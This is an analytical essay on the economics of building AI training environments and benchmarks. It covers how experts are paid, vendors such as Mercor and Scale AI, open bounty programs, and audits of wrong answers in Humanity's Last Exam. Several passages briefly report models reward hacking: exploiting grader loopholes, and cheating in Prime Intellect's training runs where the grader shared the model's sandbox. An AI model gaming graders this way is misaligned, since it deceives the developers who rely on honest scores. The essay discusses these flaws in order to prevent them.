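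Teaching is a closer comparison, because much of a teacher's work is hard to measure. In an experiment by Brown and Andrabi, described by Hoffman and Stanton, teachers in a chain of private schools in Pakistan said how much of their next raise should depend on performance. Those who wanted more than half were already better at raising test scores. Performance pay then improved the results of teachers who had asked for it by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for those who had preferred a fixed raise. Some classrooms also had more yelling and pressure on students, mainly those of teachers who had not wanted performance pay. A buyer who lets authors choose how they are paid might avoid some of this damage.

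### Pride and reputation

Many experts would fix a loophole just because it bothered them. The example allows for this by having the bookkeeper work ten units without a bonus, but it assumes that a bonus wouldn't reduce those ten. Some psychologists and economists think payment can crowd out the pleasure of doing a job well. If the bonus of 4 reduced those ten units to six, she would work ten units in total, as she did under the flat fee, and all of them would be visible.

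The evidence for crowding out is mixed. In a large experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, small payments didn't reduce online workers' effort, but the task was pressing keys, which few people enjoy. In Rwanda, according to Hoffman and Stanton, performance contracts attracted teachers with less intrinsic motivation, who made up for it by working harder. That is reassuring for employers who can measure most of what matters, but attracting less motivated people is riskier for a laboratory that can't measure how carefully authors test their graders.

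Interesting work and steady pay may be a better way to compete for careful authors. Lazear and Shaw expect people who value the work itself to move toward salaried jobs, and they cite research in which good scientists accepted lower pay for better projects.

An author who wants more work also has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to be careful even under a flat fee. Holmström says such career incentives can make bonuses unnecessary, but he warns that they distort effort in much the same way, because people try to impress others with whatever others can see. He expects these incentives to be stronger inside a firm, where employees know whom they need to impress. An author who works through a vendor may not know which laboratory bought her environment.

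Reputation worked at Safelite because colleagues could trace faults to the installer responsible. When a customer complained, the company sent a randomly chosen installer from the same shop to do the repair without pay. That installer knew who had done the original job, and those who caused too many repairs came under pressure from their colleagues to improve or resign. A vendor of environments could try something similar by recording who wrote each grader and asking authors from the same team to repair the loopholes that buyers report.

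## Hourly pay and per-task prices in laboratory contracts

Mercor mostly pays authors by the hour and sells their work by the task. When a vendor does this, an author who spends an afternoon trying to break her own grader is paid for that time, but the vendor has to cover her wages from the fixed price of the task.

### What laboratories pay

The interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026 are still the best public evidence on prices. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder called $20,000 "rare but possible", a figure that came up for especially complex programming tasks.

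The simulated software costs extra. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. A laboratory can use one copy for hundreds of tasks and keep it for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

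A researcher at one of the newer laboratories had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks, about a quarter of the number Xiaomi used in a single training step.

More recent figures cover only total sales. Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its prices may have risen, or it may just have sold more work.

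A laboratory can also pay to be the only customer. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a vendor charges $500 for a non-exclusive task and $2,250 for an exclusive one, it needs at least five buyers to earn more from the non-exclusive task. According to Kourabi and Patel, most environment start-ups have at most three customers, and most of them sell exclusively.

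An author on an hourly wage gets none of this premium. Exclusivity might also leave flaws in place for longer, because only one buyer runs the task. A vendor with five customers could hear about a loophole from any of them and fix it for all, but until then all five would be training on it. Both effects are guesses based on the contract terms.

### What experts earn

Advertised wages have reached $400 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering that much to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Rates of $100 or more are common enough that *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) treats them as the work's selling point.

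AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a broader picture by comparing many platforms' job boards. On December 4, 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table gives the highest and lowest platform median rates in five fields. The last row covers only roles open to US residents. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find unsafe behavior.

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
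|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Red-teaming and AI safety | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |

Some platforms hire in countries with lower wages, which probably explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because even among roles open to US residents, median pay for law, medicine and finance runs from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. That category can cover very different jobs, though, so a bookkeeper might not earn ten times as much by switching platforms.

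The advertised rate can also overstate what people earn. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the US, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among their problems. An expert who does two hours of unpaid training and then ten hours of work at $60 an hour averages $50 an hour.

Most of Mercor's experts seem to work part time. According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, contractors receive 60% to 70% of what the company bills, or roughly $400 million in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. Split equally, the $400 million would come to about $500 a week each, or five hours of work at $100 an hour. The payment and headcount figures come from different months, and actual earnings are surely less equal.

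The price of a task limits the hours an expert can spend on it. If Mercor's split applied to a $1,000 task, the expert would receive $600 to $700. That covers six or seven hours at $100 an hour, but less than two hours at the civil rights attorney's rate.

### When a cheap task costs more

A laboratory may spend more on computing for a task than on buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost by assuming that each attempt at a task, or rollout, will soon use 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4 model at the time, a rollout costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses it in five runs.

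If a share $u$ of the tasks turns out to be unusable, and the laboratory notices only after training on them, each usable task costs

$$\frac{P+C}{1-u}$$

where $P$ is the price of a task and $C$ the computing spent on it. Suppose one vendor charges $300 and 30% of its tasks are unusable, while another charges $1,000 and 5% are unusable. A usable task costs $2,700 / 0.7, or $3,857, from the cheap vendor and $3,400 / 0.95, or $3,579, from the expensive one.

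The result depends on when the laboratory finds the flaws and on what computing costs:

| Assumption | $300 task, 30% unusable | $1,000 task, 5% unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after training, $2,400 of computing | $3,857 | $3,579 |
| Flaws found before training, $2,400 of computing | $2,829 | $3,453 |
| Flaws found after training, $600 of computing | $1,286 | $1,684 |

If the laboratory could spot every bad task on delivery, it should buy the cheaper tasks and discard the 30% that are bad. Inspection could cost up to about $525 per task before the expensive vendor became the better choice. That would pay for about five hours of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, but no reviewer can find every loophole, even with unlimited time.

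The expensive vendor also loses its advantage if computing costs less than $1,660 per task. The same method gives $600 with 16 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's training, instead of 64. The $15 rate is what customers paid for Grok 4's output, so it is a reasonable measure of cost only if the laboratory could have sold the computing it used for training.

The formula counts only the money wasted on a bad task, but a task that teaches a model to cheat does further damage. With $600 of computing, the expensive vendor becomes the better choice again if each bad task does about $1,060 worth of damage. Nobody knows how to put a price on that damage. The flaw rates here are invented, although audits of public benchmarks make 30% look plausible, and the interviews don't show that $1,000 tasks have fewer flaws than $300 ones.

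Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have an interest in high prices. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would be spending a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices reported in Barber and Denain's interviews, from the middle of that year, were mostly lower.

### Speed, care and supervision

"It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking," one founder told Barber and Denain. An hourly wage pays experts for those iterations, but it also pays people who waste time or who have a chatbot write the task while they bill for the time.

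Vendors therefore monitor how workers spend their time. Mercor had the former journalist in 凤凰网's report install monitoring software on her computer. A former contributor to Scale AI, another large vendor, alleged in a lawsuit that the company took periodic screenshots and docked people's pay when a task took longer than estimated. Scale disputed the claims, which appear in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees.

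Deducting pay for time beyond the estimate would turn an hourly wage into something close to a flat fee. Screenshots can show that an expert is at her desk, but not whether her grader is any good.

A vendor that sells by the task has a reason to limit the author's hours. If it charges $1,000 for a task and pays the author $100 an hour, it keeps $350 when she finishes in six and a half hours, keeps nothing when she takes ten, and loses money after that. The task must pass the laboratory's checks on delivery, but a flaw those checks miss hurts the vendor only if the laboratory later finds it and asks for a repair or buys elsewhere. An author paid by the hour may therefore still feel pressure from the per-task price.

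In California, close supervision also carries a legal risk. State law presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to overtime and a minimum wage, unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A vendor that tracks an author's screen and sets her pace will find it harder to argue that she is an independent contractor, but a vendor that doesn't supervise her will know less about the work it is paying for.

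This may be part of why supervision is such a problem. Another founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work.

### Failures at Scale AI and Mercor

The worst documented failure of quality predates the boom in environments. Scale's "Bulba Experts" project was supposed to use experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's account of internal documents that Inc. obtained and reported on in 2025, contributors flooded the project with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Poor vetting may explain this as well as poor pay does, since many of the contributors evidently weren't experts.

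A plausible task written by a chatbot is harder to spot than gibberish. Researchers have measured AI use among ordinary crowd workers, but the evidence about people who write training environments is mostly that buyers worry about it.

Mercor's best-known dispute was over a pay cut. It began with Musen, a project for Meta that more than 5,000 people had worked on at its peak. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told contractors that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Mercor then offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21, so they would have to work 31% more hours to earn the same amount.

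Mercor replied that some of the reported details were inaccurate and that its work is temporary and project-based, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. In its offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by citing "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours, Futurism's *Short Changed* reports. The workers were low-paid data labelers, so the case is weak evidence about how Mercor treats experts such as tax lawyers.

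Gazetteer SF cites a Forbes report that a Mercor employee who managed a project for Anthropic paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses to his father and brother. A former colleague alleged that the father, a computer scientist, had done most of the project. The colleague also said that Mercor had no payroll system for daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through a payment app and recorded the sums as special bonuses. Mercor's spokesperson said that the co-founders didn't know about the practice, but the former colleague called it an open secret. If the allegations are right, most of the work reflected one man's judgment, although Anthropic thought it was paying for the judgment of many experts.

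Regulators and courts have looked mainly at how vendors treat workers. *Labor Department Investigating Nvidia, Amazon-Backed Startup Scale AI* (Lamba, 2025) reports that the US Department of Labor was investigating Scale in March 2025, and that the company told Reuters then that it made nearly all payments on time and resolved 90% of payment inquiries within three days. The department dropped the investigation that May. A former employee sued Scale over alleged wage theft the same day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*.

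In 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the lawsuit over screenshots and docked pay, but denied liability. A California court has provisionally approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in the state between December 2020 and February 2026.

Mercor faces similar claims. On May 8, 2026, a worker filed a proposed class action in Texas over misclassification, and Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). By then, the company had drawn at least seven class actions after a data breach (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). Mercor said the impact of the breach was "very limited".

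None of these lawsuits addresses whether badly treated authors write worse environments, but it would be surprising if insecurity had no effect. According to a Mercor listing that Katalysia reproduces, projects can end early "depending on needs and performance". The journalist in 凤凰网's report had worked for two days when her project stopped, and a manager canceled it days later. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Someone that tired is unlikely to check a grader well, and the hope of a good reputation is a weak incentive when the project may end by next week.

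### Few buyers and a few large vendors

A handful of companies provide most of the money. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Kourabi and Patel likewise found that vendors that supply experts get most of their revenue from Western laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though they think Surge also sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai.

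The sellers include a few large firms and many tiny ones. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's revenue at more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and Surge's at close to $1 billion a year. They also counted over 35 companies that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, an environment start-up. The deal puts simulated software and the experts who write tasks for it in the same company.

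Even a large vendor can lose customers quickly, though it can survive losing a big one if the others are growing fast enough. In June 2025, Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder, and within days OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that it was already cutting back. Several other laboratories also mostly stopped buying from Scale, to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted. Meta paused all its work with another vendor, Mercor, after the breach in 2026. But Mercor kept OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, and its billings doubled within four months.

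Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall. They believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more, and that it is building its own team to collect human data. xAI has hired its own tutors since it began.

Doing the work in-house saves a laboratory the vendor's margin, $300 to $400 on every $1,000 if Mercor's split is typical, and keeps its training plans secret. It might also improve graders, because an author inside the laboratory can see the rollouts in which a model exploited her mistake, while an outside author may never hear about them. Erdil and colleagues expect a shift toward full-time experts who spend months on one subject, which would suit careful work better than a series of short projects.

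### Bargaining power

Having few buyers should weaken the bargaining position of experts who write environments. If five laboratories buy nearly all expert environments, a bookkeeper who dislikes one vendor's terms will probably find that the next vendor sells to the same laboratories. Economists call a market with a single dominant buyer a monopsony, and they expect such a buyer to hold wages down. The Musen episode fits this explanation, but one vendor cutting pay on one project doesn't prove it, and none of the evidence here separates the effect of few buyers from that of many willing workers.

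Many experts are willing to do data work. They now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for such work, according to PYMNTS, and LinkedIn ranks data annotator fourth among the fastest-growing jobs in the US. Some of these workers have lost other work, sometimes to AI, and can't easily refuse an offer. The newsletter writer andersonbcdefg argues that laboratories will drop experts paid $50 to $200 an hour once models have learned their skills, much as they dropped low-paid crowd workers.

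But rare specialists evidently have bargaining power, since they can charge $400 an hour. The large differences between platforms also give an informed author some room to shop around. Bargaining power is probably weakest for people with common skills on projects where thousands do the same job.

Authors at either end seem to have no stake in the work after delivery. Under an hourly contract, an author earns nothing more when the laboratory pays a premium for exclusivity or when the same environment is sold again.

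### The variety of the data

A small group of buyers also decides which jobs become training environments. One founder told Barber and Denain, "Labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable." Environments for work that is hard to grade, such as comforting a patient, could therefore stay rare even if many nurses want to write them.

The available evidence covers public tests, not private training data. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public benchmarks for AI agents to 923 American occupations, of which only 208 have a task with at least five test questions. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells data that could fill them. The laboratories' private collections may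 also have quite different coverage. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design, so buyers are at least moving beyond code.

Having many vendors doesn't guarantee variety. andersonbcdefg complains that copies of DoorDash, Amazon and the project-management tool Linear already exist, and a new start-up can easily build another copy of something laboratories are known to buy.

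Contracts can also limit what data experts provide. The Mercor listing that Katalysia reproduces asks finance professionals for documents such as credit memos and audit reports, but only ones they created themselves and have the right to share, and it excludes anything owned by a current or former employer. This rule protects confidential information, but it also excludes most of the real files an accountant has worked on. She therefore has to invent a company, and its books may not have the kinds of irregularities found in real ones.

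## Fixed bounties for open environments

Developers of open models can't train on an environment that a laboratory has bought exclusively. Prime Intellect launched a public library of environments in August 2025. Its launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), justified the library by arguing that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. The company pays bounties to fill the library, and anyone can use the results.

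### What Prime Intellect pays for

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (October 2025) divides the bounties into two tiers. Anyone can attempt the open tasks, which are meant for beginners and pay $100 to $500. The company assigns more complex tasks, which pay $1,000 to more than $5,000, to approved applicants. It committed hundreds of thousands of dollars to the program.

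Many bounties pay for rebuilding a published benchmark or a paper's experiment in Prime Intellect's software. The fees look low for the harder jobs. Algora, a site where the company posts bounties, lists $1,200 for rebuilding the research project Writing-Zero. A full solution needs a pipeline that generates training examples, an environment for training a judging model, and a second environment that uses the judging model to train the main model. At $50 an hour, the fee covers 24 hours of work.

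Jobs like this suit programmers. The bookkeeper knows what a suspicious receipt looks like, but that won't help her port a benchmark. She would do better to propose a new environment, since the company also offers a stipend, computing and help from its researchers to people who do.

In two months, the bounties and a residency for researchers brought in more than 400 environments, and Prime Intellect counted more than 80 reviewed implementations. By February 2026, over 250 creators had made more than 1,000 environments, according to the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026). That figure includes anything people published in the library, so it doesn't show how many environments the company had reviewed or paid for.

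### What a reproduced score proves

Prime Intellect pays a bounty only after it merges the author's code into a shared repository. The environment must run with a standard test command and no extra setup, and the author must include sample outputs for the reviewer. Upper-tier rebuilds of established benchmarks must also reproduce the known scores of a relevant set of models.

Comparing a model's scores on the original environment and the copy catches many mistakes. If the model scores 60% on the original and 35% on the copy, the copy probably has a broken tool or a grader that rejects a valid format.

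Small errors are much harder to catch. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a similar rule at Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for AI models. Its maintainers investigate when a model's score differs from the published one by more than 5%. But to save money, contributors often run only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will cover.

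Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, the sample has 100 questions and the model's true score is 60%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five points. A perfect copy would then pass about three quarters of the time. A copy with a loophole that adds three points to the score would pass about two thirds of the time, so the test can barely tell them apart. On difficult agent tasks, a model may fail everything, and then matching its score of zero proves almost nothing. Abbas and colleagues have contributors read the logs in such cases to see whether something avoidable went wrong.

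Even an exact match in scores shows only that the copy is faithful. A faithful copy of SWE-bench Verified would include its flawed graders. An author who fixed them would change the scores, so she might lose her bounty for improving the environment.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes a more direct test of the tasks. The company's staff checked collections of programming tasks that other groups had released. A task's tests had to pass with the reference solution in place and fail when the code was unchanged. Of 33,894 tasks in four collections, 5,615 (17%) failed these checks. The failure rate ranged from 1% in R2E-Gym to 53% in Multi-SWE. Some tasks gave full marks to a model that had done nothing, and a bounty author who reproduced the original scores would have reproduced those undeserved marks too.

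These checks can't reveal tests that reject an unusual but correct solution, because the reference solution always passes its own tests. They also don't rule out cheating. The company has seen models cheat in its own training runs, where the grader runs in the same sandbox as the model. It now hides the grading files until scoring begins, which it calls "mitigation, not a guarantee".

### Who pays for review

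Prime Intellect's rules for contributors forbid "vibe-coded slop", meaning AI-written code that nobody checked properly. Authors may use AI tools, but they must understand the original benchmark and be ready to explain anything odd in their code instead of answering "Idk Claude did it".

With a small bounty, AI slop can earn more per hour than careful work. Suppose a careful author spends four hours on a $200 task and has an 80% chance of acceptance. She can expect $160, or $40 an hour. Someone who has an AI system write an entry in 20 minutes, with a 10% chance of acceptance, can expect $20, or $60 an hour. If only one entry in five is good, and a reviewer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour per entry, the company also spends $500 on review for every $200 bounty it pays.

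The figures are invented, but other open projects have the same problem. The webpack project, which maintains a widely used tool for web programmers, calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive" contribution because it "takes a lot of maintainer time and energy". In October 2025, Prime Intellect asked partner organizations to donate money, computing credits and reviewers' time.

The public bounty pages show that the process can be untidy. Prime Intellect's *IF-RLVR/Bench* bounty offered $200 for adapting a test of how well models follow instructions. One person asked exactly what the company wanted and announced an attempt a minute later. The page shows no answer, though one may have come elsewhere. About two weeks later, another person announced an attempt and submitted code within two days. The company could end up reviewing two versions for a single bounty.

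Prime Intellect's *ART-E / ART* bounty pays up to $800 for an email-search environment. One contributor submitted code to a different project's repository before asking whether it fitted the bounty. Another contributor announced a competing attempt a week later. Both listings already had a named owner, presumably someone who had claimed the task earlier.

An author can claim a "lock" on a task with a design document or a first draft. This should prevent duplicate work, but only if someone releases the lock when its owner gives up. Without locks, authors race to finish first, and one who spends an afternoon attacking the grader may lose her entire fee. In the upper tier, the author is chosen first, which avoids most of these problems and makes the arrangement more like an ordinary contract.

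### Earlier bounties at METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, began offering bounties for agent tasks in 2023. At first, it paid for separate stages of the work. An idea that became a full specification earned a 10% chance of $200, a good specification earned $200, and a working task earned more.

Under its final terms, METR paid at least $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. A ten-hour task earned about $3,000, plus a bonus of up to 50% if it was unusual, relevant to a threat and easy to run. METR could pay less for steps nobody had shown to work, so authors had a direct reason to test their tasks. They could share the bounty with whoever did the testing.

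Paying by the length of the task creates a different temptation, to overstate how long it takes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how the contributor, whose task METR used in its research, had to recruit and manage a playtester. No one else had completed the task under METR's supervision, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours the playtester reported. Both the contributor and the playtester earned more if that number was higher, and reporting 14 hours instead of 10 would have been worth another $1,200. The contributor was honest and trusted the playtester, but still found the arrangement disquieting.

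METR had the final say on the estimates and could arrange its own test runs. The contributor also found that leaving out every task with an estimated time hardly changed the paper's main result. If anyone did exaggerate an estimate, it probably cost METR money but did little damage to the research.

METR also wanted tasks that had never appeared online, since a model might have memorized published ones. The contributor could have reused the same ideas elsewhere and doubted that METR would have found out. Originality is therefore a hidden quality, and a bonus for it makes lying more tempting.

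METR had paid more than $100,000 in bounties by the time it stopped taking new submissions on November 18, 2024, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks without bonuses. A METR researcher who replied to the contributor estimated that timing people as they completed tasks had cost over $150,000, though not all of those tasks came from the bounty. METR gave no reason for the decision to stop submissions in *Pausing the Bounty*, but invited people to build tasks under contract instead.

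That same month, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was taking applications for its own bounty. Applicants first submitted a design, and those who passed this stage received £2,000 for computing, feedback as they worked and, where possible, an early indication of their chances. For a successful task, the institute would pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total, and it could pay more for exceptional work. This put less of the risk on task authors than METR's scheme did, but paying for development time could reward slow work unless the institute checked the hours.

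| Program | Basis of the fee | Typical fee | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, open tasks | Fixed for each task | $100–500 | None beyond acceptance |
| Prime Intellect, by application | Fixed for each task | $1,000 to over $5,000 | None beyond acceptance |
| METR, final terms | Hours a professional would need | $3,000 for a ten-hour task | Up to 50% more; less for untested steps |
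| UK AISI | Hours of development | £3,000–15,000 | Higher fee for exceptional work |

UK AISI extended its bounty deadline because of unexpectedly high interest, but there is no public tally of the tasks it bought. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract for research and evaluations that UK AISI awarded to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. That amount would have paid for more than 300 bounties of £15,000. The notice doesn't mention the bounty, so the contract may not have replaced it.

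### Maintenance after payment

An environment can break even if nobody edits it. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, which then ran Inspect Evals, reported that some tests had stopped working entirely after an external software library changed. Other tests can start behaving differently without anyone noticing, which is worse for a developer training on the scores.

A flat fee gives the author no financial reason to fix any of this, since she keeps the money whether the environment runs for three years or three weeks. She may fix things anyway, out of pride or because her name is on the work. METR credited its authors and treated the bounty as a way to find people to hire. But an author who has already been hired, or has lost interest in AI, has less reason to come back.

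None of the three programs advertised payment to task authors for later repairs. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) states that UK AISI will maintain tasks after submission, and it requires task authors to supply a file that makes this easier. It also asks for tasks that will stay difficult for 12 to 24 months, which suggests that the institute didn't expect to maintain most of them for long. Prime Intellect's staff regularly update the 23 collections of tasks that the company has adapted itself.

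The best evidence on upkeep costs comes from Inspect Evals, because UK AISI has paid for that work separately. Arcadia Impact had done about £110,000 of work under its contracts by autumn 2025. For the next three months it wanted three full-time-equivalent staff, but AISI's £53,000 covered only 1.2. Individual grantmakers then supplied another $50,000, bringing the budget to about £90,000.

The library has about 90 evaluations, so that comes to £1,000 each for three months, or £4,000 a year. Much of the money went on management, reviewing new contributions and helping users. Even if only a tenth went on simple upkeep, that £400 a year per evaluation would use up most or all of a lower-tier Prime Intellect bounty.

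The money went to the library's maintainers rather than the people who had written the tests, but the maintainers still couldn't keep up. By May 2026, the library had more than 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* announced that maintaining them all in one package was "not sustainable". People who write new evaluations now host their own code, and the library only lists it. They no longer face a long review, but they are responsible for repairs, which the new arrangement doesn't pay for.

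In principle, anyone who uses an open environment can read its grader and fix errors, an advantage over environments that a single laboratory keeps secret. But someone has to check each fix, and Inspect Evals accepts code changes only from contributors it has already approved, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (November 2026). Other users who find a broken grader can report it and upload their logs, then wait for the maintainers to act.

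## Humanity's Last Exam and its prizes for questions that models fail

Prime Intellect, METR and UK AISI offered a fee for any task that met their standards. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, used prizes instead when they built Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for language models. They invited experts to send in questions, kept only those that leading models got wrong, and paid for the best 550.

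An exam question is much simpler than a training environment. It has no software to operate, and its grader is little more than the answer key that the question's author supplied. If the key is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers. Several groups have tried to count how often this happens in Humanity's Last Exam, so the exam offers unusually good evidence about this kind of hidden flaw.

### Prizes, co-authorship and a filter

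The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* announced a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper on the exam, and contributors with more accepted questions would be listed higher. The paper later appeared in *Nature*, so for many young academics co-authorship was probably worth more than a $500 prize.

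The organizers asked for original questions, free of tricks, with answers that other experts in the field would accept. They strongly encouraged submissions from people with technical careers or doctoral training, because undergraduates' questions had been too easy for the models.

Before an author could submit a question, the organizers' software tested it on several leading models, such as GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. This is a difficulty filter, a rule that accepts or rewards a question only if chosen models fail it.

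The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and that went to expert reviewers. Review reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 questions of the public exam, which came from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organizers also kept a private set to catch models that had memorized the public one.

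Someone who wrote a question that the models failed had about a 4% chance of a prize. The prize pool averages $38 for each of the 13,000 such questions, which would pay for 46 minutes of work at $50 an hour and leave little time for double-checking an answer.

### What reviewers had to check

The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organizers and trained reviewers approved the best questions. Question writers had to supply a detailed solution, their name and their institution.

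But reviewers didn't need to verify the full accuracy of the reasoning in that solution if this would take more than five minutes, according to the organizers' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In five minutes, a chemist can see that a question is clear and looks difficult. She usually can't repeat a calculation that took its author an afternoon, so the correctness of many answers remained hidden.

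The organizers released the exam in January 2025 and ran a "bug bounty" for the public to report errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* records that the bounty ended on March 21 and that the organizers removed every correctly reported error. They also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and finalized the public set at 2,500 questions in April.

### How many of the answers are wrong?

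In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for science, published the best-known audit of the exam. It checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its literature-search agent and independent experts, and found that published research contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit covered 321 questions and that the literature supported about half of the answers. The verdict on the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

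An answer that contradicts the literature can still be right, since the exam's rules allowed question writers to draw on unpublished research, which may overturn older results. But this seems unlikely to explain more than a few of the 90 or so disputed answers.

The organizers responded with their own checks in a later version of their paper. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the exam. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate is 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count against an answer. They argue that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level tests, and point out that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. They also set up HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep correcting.

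Their argument is reasonable for medicine in general but less convincing for this exam, because the call for questions required answers that other experts would accept. If experts disagree about an answer, the question does not meet that requirement, even if nobody can prove the answer wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, leading models made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed repairs to the fixable questions, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143 (46%). The other 689 (28%) remain uncertain.

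The share of the exam that is wrong may be lower than 73%, because some of the repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, and others corrected notation. Many of the uncertain questions are in fields like engineering and the humanities, where the team didn't attempt repairs because it couldn't check answers reliably.

The models' scores give a rough idea of how many repairs mattered. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only questions, it rose about 10 points. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up 10/38, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

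The physics questions have errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, answering a question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The question's author assumed ten million, so a model that assumes one million is marked wrong, even though that choice is equally standard.

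| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Literature contradicts the answer | 29% |
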